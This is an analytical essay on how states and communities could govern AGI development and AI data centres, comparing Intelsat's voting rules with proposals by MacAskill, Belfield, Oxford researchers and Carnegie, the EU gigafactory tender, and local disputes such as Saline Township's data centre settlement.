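The treaty gives every signatory one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, although Forethought's summary describes voting there as weighted. Weighted votes still mattered most, because the Board used them and did most of the practical work.

Each signatory's investment had to match its share of the system's use. Its votes on the Board were based only on international traffic and domestic calls across seas or similar barriers, so ordinary domestic traffic raised a member's required investment without raising its votes. If one governor had more than 40 per cent of the votes, the excess was divided equally among the other governors. With 20 governors, a member entitled to 60 per cent would lose 20 points and each of the other 19 would gain a little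 over one, so a governor entitled to 2 per cent would end up with about 3.

The Board could pass a substantive proposal with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. An American governor with 40 per cent of the votes could always block the first route, because the others had only 60 per cent, but needed three other governors to block the second. Under the interim rules the United States had been able to block any proposal alone, so losing this veto was arguably a bigger change than the cap.

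Members also gained more freedom to build regional systems. The 1964 founders had wanted a single global network, and in 1965 the United States barred launches of rival communications satellites from its territory. The permanent agreement kept the goal of a single system but let members set up separate ones after a consultation that could produce only recommendations.

Competition eventually undid the arrangement. Domestic satellites took some of Intelsat's business in the 1970s, regional satellites took more in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took its telephone calls between fixed points in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge every member the same rate for the same kind of service, so when it cut prices to keep customers in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Developed countries lost interest in supporting it, and after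 the Cold War the United States had less reason to pay for goodwill. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### The case for an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the early Intelsat is a promising model for an international project to build AGI. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, while the rival Soviet network, Intersputnik, stayed small. The Americans had the technology to act alone but thought they would gain more influence by sharing. Allies got technical information, a return on their money and some votes. Governments also used the project to change the technology. Intelsat's satellites stayed above fixed points on the Earth and worked with simpler ground stations than AT&T's satellites would have needed.

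They suggest that Intelsat's approach might suit AGI if AGI is only a few years away. A small group reached agreement within two years by settling interim terms and leaving the harder questions for later.

One successful case can show that such a project is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often one would succeed. The paper also covers Intelsat's early history much more closely than its decline. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that governments had paid for much of the satellite research and owned all the rockets, whereas private companies lead in AI and own almost all the chips. The US government could protect Intelsat by refusing to launch its competitors' satellites. To protect an AGI project in the same way, it would have to stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from working independently.

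In 1964 the Americans gave up long-term influence over Intelsat because they expected the early decisions to matter most. When members began renegotiating the terms in 1969, Europe had bargaining power because its technology was catching up. If early control of AGI led to a lasting lead, a promise to renegotiate later would be worth much less to the other members.

### The 52 per cent proposal

MacAskill set out a fuller plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose role in making chips gives them bargaining power. Members would stop large training runs outside the project, and the project would hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to develop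 its models.

The United States would own 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would together own 15 per cent. The plan reserves 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither attacked members nor tried to train very large models without permission. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries would vote.

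The United States could decide most questions alone by simple majority. Major decisions, such as which values to build into a model and when to release it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

Suppose that countries hold all the equity, that all of it carries votes, and that the founders other than the United States vote together. The United States and these founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds, while the United States and the rest of the world would have 85 per cent. If only the vote threshold applied, the coalition count used for Intelsat would give the United States 60 per cent of the power and each of the other two groups 20 per cent, as under Intelsat's 8.5 rule.

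Requiring the founders' approval changes that, because the rest of the world can no longer replace them in a winning coalition. The United States and the other founders then each have 50 per cent of the power. Like Canada, Australia and Japan under Intelsat's 12.5 rule, the rest of the world has no power despite holding 33 per cent of the equity, and it would matter only when the founders disagreed.

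The two-thirds threshold could also fail to restrain the United States. Shares bought by companies would carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77. That is 67.5 per cent, enough to reach two-thirds without any other member. It would have the same share at the start, before any of the 23 per cent was sold, if unsold shares did not count. The only remaining check would be the requirement for the founders' approval, which MacAskill includes in his summary but omits from his draft treaty, probably by oversight.

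Starting or pausing a training run is not on his list of major decisions. The project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could decide when to train. The other founders would rely on physical controls. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

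In a footnote to the online forum version of *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept this. He suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed share of the chips and destroy that share if it thought others were breaking the agreement. A founder could then remove its own chips from the project but not stop the rest.

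MacAskill calls the work unfinished and says he is sure many of its details are wrong. He has also become more hesitant about the idea itself. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving itself through software alone would make only modest progress, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to align their models with human wishes. He tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, but worries that its decisions could be slow and poor, and that a monopoly could concentrate power.

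### Leaks, armies and absent states

Intelsat appealed to its members partly because they could use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties. Sharing an AGI model in the same way would let any member, or anyone who stole a member's copy, run it without the others' consent. Adding governments to the project also gives spies more targets.

MacAskill proposes dividing the encrypted model among the founders, perhaps with Shamir's Secret Sharing. The simplest version of this technique hides a number as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis. Each participant gets one point on the line. Any two participants can draw the line and find the number, but one point alone reveals nothing because infinitely many lines pass through it. With a more complicated curve, any six of nine founders could recover the key to the model, while any five would learn nothing.

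This would protect the model in storage, but to run it, the project would have to decrypt it. Whoever controlled the machines used for this might be able to copy the model unless the chips prevented it. The agreement of six founders would therefore matter much less after the first use.

Military value makes a shared project harder to start. Intelsat could offer specialised services, such as navigation or weather satellites, only for non-military purposes, and armed forces built their own classified systems. This was tolerable because military satellites did not threaten the civilian network. MacAskill's plan depends on a monopoly that a separate military AGI would break, so armies would have to use the shared models or go without AGI.

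MacAskill and Hadshar suggest keeping membership to countries that already share intelligence, or giving later members less access to the technology. They also hope AI might help check that nobody misuses the models. Restricting membership makes secrecy easier but leaves more people without a say. The nine proposed founding countries have about 9 per cent of the world's population.

MacAskill calls the limited membership "unrepresentative and unjust" but thinks the United States would not accept less influence. The plan offers other countries money and promises in return for restraint. Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If every country took part, Kenya would receive about 0.06 per cent of the project. Under the draft treaty, countries outside the project would receive profits but no votes, so the student in Nairobi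 would benefit without her government having a say. Even a member would need more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board.

Intelsat became more inclusive. None of its 19 founders was in Africa or Latin America, but membership was open to any state in the International Telecommunication Union, and many developing countries joined. By 1973 each had as many votes in the Assembly as the United States. But that equality came after the early technical decisions and applied only in bodies with less practical power than the Board.

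Giving a state a vote does not necessarily give its citizens a say either. Only four of the 19 founders, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the Vatican, were to sign Intelsat's operating terms as governments. Most others named a postal or telephone body, such as the Deutsche Bundespost in West Germany. Britain named the Postmaster General, who was a minister. The United States named COMSAT, a company in which the public had three of 15 directors, and COMSAT cast 61 per cent of the votes.

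These agencies answered to their governments under national law, and technical experts were a sensible choice for decisions about ground stations. Most voters probably had no opinion on ground stations, but they are much more likely to care about what an AGI may do. MacAskill's plan gives companies no votes, which removes the COMSAT problem, but it does not specify how each government would decide its vote. A parliament could require its representative to seek approval before major decisions, or a citizens' panel could advise on them. Without such a rule, whoever led the government at the time would probably decide the vote.

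### Sharing data centres instead of models

Intelsat was closer to a shared data centre than to a shared AI model. Members jointly owned the satellites, but most ground stations belonged to the countries that used them, and each country sent its own calls. States could likewise jointly own data centres, divide the capacity by quota, and train or run their own models on it.

This would remove the main reason for sharing secrets, since each member could keep its models encrypted and separate. Members would also need to trust each other less, so a wider group could join. They would vote on who pays, which chips to use, the price of capacity and how much each member gets. They would no longer vote on the values and release of a common model.

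Use would be harder to control than on a telephone network, which can run safely without its owners knowing what callers say. A member could use its share of a data centre to train a dangerous model. The draft treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A member with a tenth of a campus like Milam County's would have the equivalent of about 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would reach that threshold in about four months at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The other members would need a way to measure its use and the power to cut it off.

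Location matters more for data centres than it did for satellites, which orbit outside any country's territory. A host state can seize a data centre or cut off the electricity, whatever its share of the votes. Spreading sites among members would protect each member from any one host. But if each member controlled only the site on its own land, the consortium would have little left to vote on.

A group of governments could rent a campus from a developer such as SB Energy instead of building one, much as COMSAT hired manufacturers to build Intelsat's satellites. At the rate the tenant pays in Austin, the Milam County site would cost about $2.9 billion a year before chips, and a member with a 2 per cent quota would owe about $57 million. As the tenant, the group would make the decisions OpenAI now makes there about who receives the capacity, what members can do with it and when to stop. The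 landlord, lenders and local authorities would keep most of their present roles.

The group's votes would cover only the capacity it rented. Intelsat had almost no competitors in its first decade, partly because the American government prevented others from launching. A members' data centre would open in a market where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had far more compute, and the members' rules would not apply to that compute.

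## What states can bargain with: chips, sites, money and membership

States that want a say over the compute of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic have to bargain for it, because those companies have no duty to accept terms from a group of governments. The companies will accept if they need something the governments control and would rather take the terms than go without it or get it elsewhere.

A government can roughly estimate how much it can ask for from what delay costs the developer. If a year's delay takes about 5 per cent off a data centre's lifetime value, a government that can get the site running a year sooner might obtain a few per cent of its capacity free of charge. No developer would give away a third of the capacity for that, though it might willingly sell a third at the market rate. The developer will also compare the terms other countries set. If Finland, Canada and Norway all set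 the same conditions, it gains nothing by moving from one to another, which is the main reason for states to bargain as a group.

### Four things a consortium needs

Very few companies design and make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and American firms such as Nvidia design them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found only one to three companies at many steps in the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters agree to control.

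The Dutch and Taiwanese governments can refuse export licences, so they could also attach conditions to them. These conditions would apply wherever a developer built, which makes chips the strongest of the four levers. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Such an agreement could secure safety conditions and even a veto over some training runs. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence against China, so they are unlikely to press the US government or US companies very hard.

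Sites and power are easier to bargain with because the host state already has legal authority over them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a host government can tax the operator, inspect the site, insist on local partners and require certain data to stay in the country. It could also ask for reserved computing capacity. These conditions cover only the machines on its land, and the developer can train its next model elsewhere.

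Investing sovereign capital is the natural way for a state to get a board seat, provided there is a company with a board. But a developer can replace that capital more easily than chips or a grid connection, because banks, bond investors and Nvidia also finance data centres. A state might get more in return for a guarantee like the one Nvidia has reportedly given in Ohio, because few others could offer it. The state could make the guarantee void if the tenant broke agreed safety rules, which would give the lenders their own reason to watch the tenant.

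States can offer access to their markets in return for limits on how AI is used. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models sold in the EU if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations, wherever the developer trained them. The act's highest fines, for uses it bans, are €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Korea Times' *Who controls data controls the future* notes. A developer can avoid these rules by staying out of the EU. It would lose many customers, but it could still train the model and sell it everywhere else.

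### Three plans for sharing

Belfield's larger plan is a public-private partnership led by the United States. Governments and companies would buy chips together, build one very large cluster in America and train frontier models there. The likely partners are Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies helped pay for the aircraft and were placed in one of three tiers according to their contributions. A country's tier determined how much technology it received, which subcontracts it could bid for and how early it got the planes.

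The partnership would begin with a pilot and buy each new generation of chips only if the previous stage had gone well. Companies' own frontier projects might later join it, and chipmakers might then temporarily sell their best chips only to the partnership.

In the partnership Belfield describes, the allies would have no vote. He considered unanimity, one vote per state and votes weighted by money, and thought each could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects Washington to consult its partners and then decide. They could object, or leave and take their money with them, but the threat to leave would give them control only if Washington couldn't manage without them. Belfield ranks the partnership above private and national projects for legitimacy but last for feasibility. The legitimacy ranking seems generous for a project in which one government decides.

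*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its intended members are "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some compute, but too little compute to reach the frontier alone. The paper projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Members would share the costs and receive licences to the resulting models, either equally or in proportion to what each put in. Appointed managers would make decisions quickly under the oversight of member states, but the paper leaves the voting rules to the founders.

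Costs have since exceeded the projection. The Milam County campus alone should cost $32.5 billion by the end of 2028. Abecassis and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a group can come close to the frontier with less, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did. That is a fair point, though both companies were still behind the leaders. Abecassis and colleagues also acknowledge in their notes that the partnership would depend on American chips. This is a more serious weakness, because a partnership designed to escape American control would need American permission to buy its hardware.

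The coalition that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends is much looser, with no treaty and no common governing body. The United States and other democracies would screen one another's investments faster, recognise one another's safety tests and agree on what developers must disclose. They would also give one another preferential access to chips. President Biden's "diffusion rule" sorted countries into tiers of chip access, and Carnegie suggests negotiating such tiers with allies instead of imposing them. Different groups would handle different problems, so India, Japan and the United States might lead on minerals, for example, and the G7 on taxes.

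Each member would keep its powers over its own sites but gain no say over other members' sites. Carnegie wants democracies to build first and work out much of the governance later. This order suits host states, because a company that has sunk billions into a campus is easier to regulate than one still choosing a location. It suits investors and chip suppliers less well, because their bargaining power is greatest before they hand over the money or chips.

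### Europe's gigafactories

Only the EU has put a joint scheme of this kind out to tender. In July 2026 the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". The European Commission expects up to €10 billion of EU and national money to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists 18 states that have signed the purchasing agreement, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland.

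Much less money is certain. In the first phase, the EU would contribute €1 billion, with €100 million for each of four medium-sized sites and €200 million for each of three large ones. States must at least match this. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Stan (2026) also points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will be American.

Private consortia will own and run the sites. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describe the public side as an "anchor customer" that buys computing time over five years instead of shares. Each bidder must appoint a coordinator under European control. The specifications count golden shares, veto rights and commercial or financial ties as forms of control, along with majority ownership. American cloud companies can still take part as partners or large customers, and can run the capacity they rent on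 their own terms. In March the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium that such companies dominate.

The specifications cap the EU's payment at 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. If states matched it, the public would pay up to 34 per cent, but its share of the capacity would depend on the price per chip-hour. Suppose a large site opens with the minimum of 40,000 chips, measured as Nvidia H100 equivalents, and the public spends €400 million on access. Over five years the chips can supply about 1.75 billion chip-hours. The public would get 11 per cent of them at €2 an hour and 23 per cent at €1. The site also has to serve other customers. If a government wanted a large block of chips at once to train a big model, the operator would only have to make its best efforts to provide one.

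The public has more control over ownership. A Public Governance Body must approve any substantial change in a site's owners, finances or purpose, and any deal with a foreign customer that raises security concerns. It also monitors who uses the machines, including the customers of American cloud companies. But these powers give it no obvious way to stop a dangerous training run by a European customer.

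The seven sites would be small by American standards. At full size, they would have a combined minimum capacity of 600,000 H100 equivalents, about a quarter of what Epoch AI projects for Milam County.

### One host at a time

OpenAI for Countries offers each government a separate deal. The company wanted ten projects in its first round, each with its own group of funders, according to Goldman. This puts the host in a weaker position than a bloc would have, because OpenAI can compare the host's offer with the others.

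The first deal, announced in May 2025, was for a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati technology group G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres of at least equal size in the United States. The host therefore provides the land, the power and the builder, while American companies run the machines and the US government decides whether the chips may be exported. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to attach security measures to such partnerships in the Gulf, so most of the conditions were likely to come from the US side.

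In Norway, the data-centre company Nscale and the industrial group Aker planned to jointly own a site at Narvik, with OpenAI as the customer. The Norwegian government had its ordinary powers over planning, tax and electricity, but no share in the venture. When Microsoft took over the capacity that OpenAI gave up, the companies made that decision themselves. Under the gigafactory rules, a public body could have reviewed a new foreign customer of that size if it raised security concerns.

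| Design | Members | What members receive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, close allies and companies | Use of the shared models | Washington, after consulting the others |
| Oxford blueprint | Mid-sized powers, without the United States or China | Licences to the shared models | The members, under rules still to be written |
| Carnegie coalition | The United States and other democracies | Easier investment and better access to chips | Each government, on its own territory |
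| EU gigafactories | The EU, 18 states and private consortia | Computing time | The consortium, with a public veto over new owners and some foreign customers |
| OpenAI for Countries | One host state per deal | A local data centre and an adapted ChatGPT | Mostly OpenAI and its partners |

### When a partner breaks the deal

All these designs assume that partners who need each other will keep their promises. American export controls on chips show what happens when a supplier withholds its goods. China made only 1 to 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate, so the controls have hurt it. But they did not stop DeepSeek from building a strong model, and smugglers got around them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes one network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. China set aside up to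 $47.5 billion more for its own chip industry in 2024. It also refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers need, and Just Security notes that it has restricted their export.

China's dependence gave Washington a way to slow it down, but also gave China a reason to become less dependent. A Dutch or Taiwanese refusal to supply a consortium would probably work even more slowly, because chips already installed keep running. Carnegie assumes in its cost model that operators replace them every four years. TSMC would lose its biggest customers immediately, while those customers could carry on for some time with the chips they had. Withholding chips is therefore a reasonable way to enforce conditions on a consortium's next data centre, but a poor way to stop an existing one quickly.

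Governments have often nationalised oil fields, which go on producing under new owners. Political scientists call this the obsolescing bargain, because the investor's power fades once it has paid for the wells. AI data centres fit the pattern less well, and seizing one for profit makes little sense. The host would own chips that it could not easily replace, and it would lose the model developer's updates, so whatever it ran there would soon fall behind.

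A host state might seize a site to get a copy of a powerful model, since it would need only one, or to give its army the chips, which would stay useful for a few years. It could also threaten to turn the site off, which takes no technical skill. Carnegie compares this power to that of an oil exporter in OPEC, and thinks that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would be enough to do real damage. The threat is credible partly because the host would lose only rent and taxes, whereas the developer might lose customers around the world.

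The partners' need for each other also does not restrain outsiders. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Spreading sites over several countries, as Bostrom suggests, would help protect them against attack as well as seizure, but would be somewhat less efficient.

The last case, in which the leading state leaves, is the hardest for the allies. The obvious precedent is the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American atomic work after the war. In Belfield's partnership the cluster would stand in the United States, under American security, so the United States would keep nearly everything if it left. Belfield thinks the allies could respond with their own project, combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian talent, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. He calls this a second-best option and doubts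 that the East Asian members would risk losing American protection for it.

The Oxford design doesn't solve this problem either, because the United States can block chip sales to a partnership it never joined. The EU has letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, but the American government decides what those companies may export. Its policy can also change quickly. In May 2025, the Trump administration was preparing to withdraw the diffusion rule that Biden had issued only months earlier.

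Mutual dependence restrains small partners much more than the largest one. Allies can reduce this gap by seeking assets they would keep if the partnership ended. Belfield describes two ways for members to use a shared model. They could send requests to a central service in the United States, which could cut them off the same day, or a licensed company in each country could hold its own copy. Local copies make theft more likely, but a member with one could keep using it after the United States left, at least until its chips wore out. An ally without a vote may benefit more from a local copy than from a seat at the consultations.

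### Small groups, wide groups and the countries left out

A wider group represents more of the people its decisions affect, but it may take longer to agree. The gigafactories show how slow even a moderately wide group can be. The Commission once hoped to choose sites by the end of 2025. It expected four or five proposals but received 77, covering 60 possible locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria* (2026) reported that nobody had submitted a bid by 22 October 2026, three weeks before the deadline.

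The Commission moved the deadline to December. In November it gave the medium-sized sites until February 2027 so that "all Member States" could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The larger sites later got until 30 December because bidders needed more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Only the medium-sized sites' delay clearly came from involving many states, since the slowest national budget set the date for everyone, whereas private bidders can be slow however many states take part.

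The EU could have let states that were ready go first and others buy computing time later. The tender already permits that for states without a site of their own. The Oxford researchers propose something similar, with founding members, research partners and several levels in between. Intelsat grew the same way, though latecomers joined after the founders had settled the main technical questions. Later entry is a fair compromise if the founders leave the important decisions open or agree in advance to vote on them again.

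Later entry helps only countries with something to offer. Carnegie expects those that bring fast permits, land, clean power, money or skills to have the most influence over AI. Pax Silica, the Trump administration's coalition to secure the AI supply chain, also seems to pick members for their capabilities, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Many countries have little to offer. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted a public cloud region, and 30 of those had the specialised chips that AI uses. The researchers who made the count call places without such chips the "Compute Desert".

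Belfield gives a moral and a practical argument for including poorer countries. Everyone bears some risk from AI, so everyone should share its benefits. Criminals who misuse AI from a poorly governed country can also harm people in rich ones, so rich countries have a reason to pay for cooperation. He compares this with the Nagoya Protocol, in which states that hold valuable genetic resources share in the profits from them, and wonders whether the text and images that poorer countries supply for training could play the same role. This bargaining chip seems weak to me, since developers have already collected most of that material without asking.

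Poorer countries could also pool their resources. The technology executive Bijan Burnard proposes in The Korea Times that smaller states jointly finance and govern regional data centres, because nearly all of the roughly $100 billion that governments will spend on their own AI this year is going to rich countries. Pooling would at least give the members votes, but they would get little compute unless somebody else helped to pay.

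A small set-aside in a large campus would give states substantial computing capacity. One per cent of the Milam County site is about 25,000 H100 equivalents, slightly more than the 24,000 or so in Jupiter, the German machine that EuroHPC treats as Europe's most powerful AI supercomputer. That share would cost about $325 million to build. If a regional body held the lease, its member governments would decide who used that capacity and for what, but they would have no say over the other 99 per cent.

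A host or chip-making state could easily ask for one per cent of capacity to be set aside for countries that can offer little in return. But doing so would use up some of its own bargaining power, and its voters may prefer to have that capacity themselves. The Dutch government, for example, could make the set-aside a condition of its export licences, though it would owe an explanation to a Dutch hospital waiting for compute.

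## Local consent to data centres

Townships, cities and counties control the permission every compute consortium needs to build on a particular piece of land. Each permission covers only one site, so it gives less control than a licence to export chips. But residents can influence these decisions without going through a national government. Across the United States in 2026, they did so by speaking at meetings, signing petitions, voting and suing.

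### How Saline Township approved a campus it had rejected

The property developer Related Digital is building a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. The project needed the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland, and on 10 September 2025 the elected board refused by four votes to one. Two days later Related Digital and the landowners sued, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

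They accused Saline Township of exclusionary zoning. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) explains that a local government in Michigan may not completely ban a lawful and economically viable land use if suitable land exists and there is a "demonstrated need" for the use. The board settled within weeks. In WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025), the township's attorney, Fred Lucas, asks residents not to take the vote as support. He said the trustees had to weigh the deal against what might happen to the township and the land without it.

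The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge turns into a court order, and it allowed the campus with conditions. Planet Detroit (2025) listed $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for community investment and a fund to dismantle the site eventually. Michigan Public puts the developer's pledge at $10 million. The developer must also use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its water, monitor the aquifer and keep to the approved site plan without expanding, according to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*. It must pay to fix neighbours' wells if its operations dry them up.

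The utility, DTE Electric, then asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve special contracts to supply 1,383 megawatts. The commission invited comments but has no authority over where data centres go or how much water they use. It approved the contracts in December 2025 on two main conditions, set out in its *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025). DTE must absorb any costs it cannot recover from Oracle's subsidiary, and in an emergency it must cut the data centre's power before anyone else's.

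The Michigan Public Service Commission approved DTE's data centre contracts without a contested case, a trial-like hearing in which outside parties can see documents and question witnesses. The Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026) reports that the commissioners unanimously refused a rehearing in March and gave no explanation at their meeting. The Attorney General had objected that the contracts were heavily redacted and that many of the conditions seemed to require only repeated assurances from DTE.

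The tax break went worst for the township. In May 2026 Oracle applied for a 50 per cent cut in property tax for 12 years on a project it now valued at $43.1 billion, up from $4.8 billion during the settlement. After two meetings with long public comment, the board voted on 14 July to give the tax break on only $4.8 billion, but it reversed itself three days later. According to the Saline Post's *Saline Hears Legal Threat, Relents to Oracle's Ask for Maximum Tax Break*, another township attorney, David Landry, had warned that the judgment obliged the board to grant the maximum exemption, and that Oracle's side would sue and win. This time the trustees voted before they heard public comment, and the audience booed, according to CBS News' *Saline Township reverses vote to limit Oracle's data center tax break*.

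| Step | Who could speak | Who decided | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | Residents, at board meetings | The elected board | The developer sued in county court |
| Settlement | Only the parties, in court | The board and a judge | A neighbour asked to join the case, and the judge refused |
| Power contracts | Anyone, by comment | Three commissioners whom the governor appointed | Rehearing, which the commission refused, then the state Court of Appeals |
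| Tax break | Residents, at board meetings | The board, bound by the settlement | A resident has asked the State Tax Commission to stop it |
| River permit | Normally anyone, by comment | Normally the state environment department | Normally an administrative hearing, then court |

The neighbour, Kathryn Haushalter, alleged that the board had not voted in public to settle. In February 2026 a judge held that she had no right to join a closed case, Planet Detroit reported. The case had been open for 33 days. *Saline River at center of permit request* (Braddock, 2026) describes the request for a river permit, which came up in July, when construction was already under way. Residents could therefore speak at most stages but never had a vote on the project, and the trustees they had elected lost most of their control once the board settled.

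### Ballots, recalls and moratoria

Voters in other places made the decision themselves. Amazon had planned to start building a $2 billion data centre in 2028 in Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people. In November more than 78 per cent of Sunbury's voters backed a ban on data centres larger than 25 megawatts, which blocked the project, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

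National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters chose new limits in 40 of them. Other counts include a few more measures but show much the same result. The most common limit was a cap of 25 megawatts. The Saline campus would draw 55 times that, so these caps allow small data centres but effectively ban the large ones that AI developers want.

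Residents' petitions began more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, organisers needed 212 valid signatures to put a ban on the ballot. They submitted 301, of which officials accepted 192, then added another 37 valid signatures hours before the deadline. About 77 per cent of voters approved the ban. The developer had already withdrawn its zoning request after residents filled public meetings, so the vote mostly protected residents against future applicants.

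Other ballots dealt with decisions that officials had already made. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres on particular plots. Piqua voters banned data centres within the city and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta data centre a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. The ban gives voters control over future projects but may do nothing about the Meta site, because state law often protects a developer that already has its approvals.

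Harwood, North Dakota, which has about 800 people, was the only town to side with the industry. About three-quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow data centre development. Applied Digital is building a campus there, with Oracle as the eventual customer, and construction began less than a month after residents first heard of the project. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that a councilman had warned that the developer might take its land out of the town, along with the tax revenue, if the measure passed. The organiser of the petition complained that the town had worded the question so badly that he would have voted no himself.

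A moratorium pauses new permits for a fixed time, usually so that officials can write rules. At least 24 Indiana counties had passed one by August, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year statewide pause. In Michigan, where Wayne County has halted work at a Google site, campaigners expect the incoming Benson administration to follow, according to *Oracle exec says tech industry mishandled Saline Township data center rollout* (Blitchok, 2026). A moratorium leaves a community free to decide later, but only on projects that don't yet have permits.

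### What six months is worth

A community that can refuse a data centre can also charge for its approval. For a 100-megawatt American site, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that losing typical state tax breaks costs about 60 per cent as much as a year's delay, or some $300 million if the delay costs $500 million. If the cost of delay rises evenly, each month costs about $42 million, so a six-month approval process costs about $250 million and losing the tax breaks costs the company about as much as seven months of delay.

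Speed is therefore worth as much to the company as a large subsidy. But a town, like a host state, can't charge the whole $250 million, because the company can build elsewhere. If one town needs six months to decide and the next-best site needs nine, the faster town's approval is worth about $125 million more, and the company might rationally pay up to that much for it. If both need six months, the company gains nothing by paying either more than it would cost to move.

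The cost of delay also doesn't rise evenly. A month lost before the developer has ordered anything costs less than a month lost with builders and chips waiting. If the grid connection will take two years, the town can hold six months of hearings during that time at almost no cost to anyone. Officials who want time to consult should first ask the utility when it can connect the site.

Saline Township got far less than one would expect from these figures. If the cost of delay rises in proportion to load, a year's delay to the campus there would cost around $6.9 billion, or $19 million a day. This overstates the loss, because a site that large opens in stages. Even so, the $14 million in payments that Planet Detroit itemised would equal the cost of only a day or two of delay.

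The township could not hold out for more because it expected to lose in court, and because even a relatively small sum can frighten a township. In July, Landry warned the board that damages could be $1.1 million to $1.5 million, which at the upper end is about $660 per resident. A state fund that paid small towns' legal costs would probably increase their bargaining power more than another round of hearings, though it would not have changed the law on exclusionary zoning.

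### Who can enforce a promise

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises jobs, payments or limits on power and water use. In return, the local government or a coalition of unions, churches and residents' groups promises to support the project, or at least not to sue. A coalition may represent residents better than a timid local board does, but it isn't elected, and it can't stop a neighbour who never joined from suing.

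In general, residents who did not sign a contract can sue over a broken promise only if the contract names them as beneficiaries with the right to enforce it. The promise also has to be specific. Saline Summit reports that Saline's developer promised noise would be "no louder than a household refrigerator". A breach would be easier to prove in court if the contract set a limit in decibels, measured at the property line.

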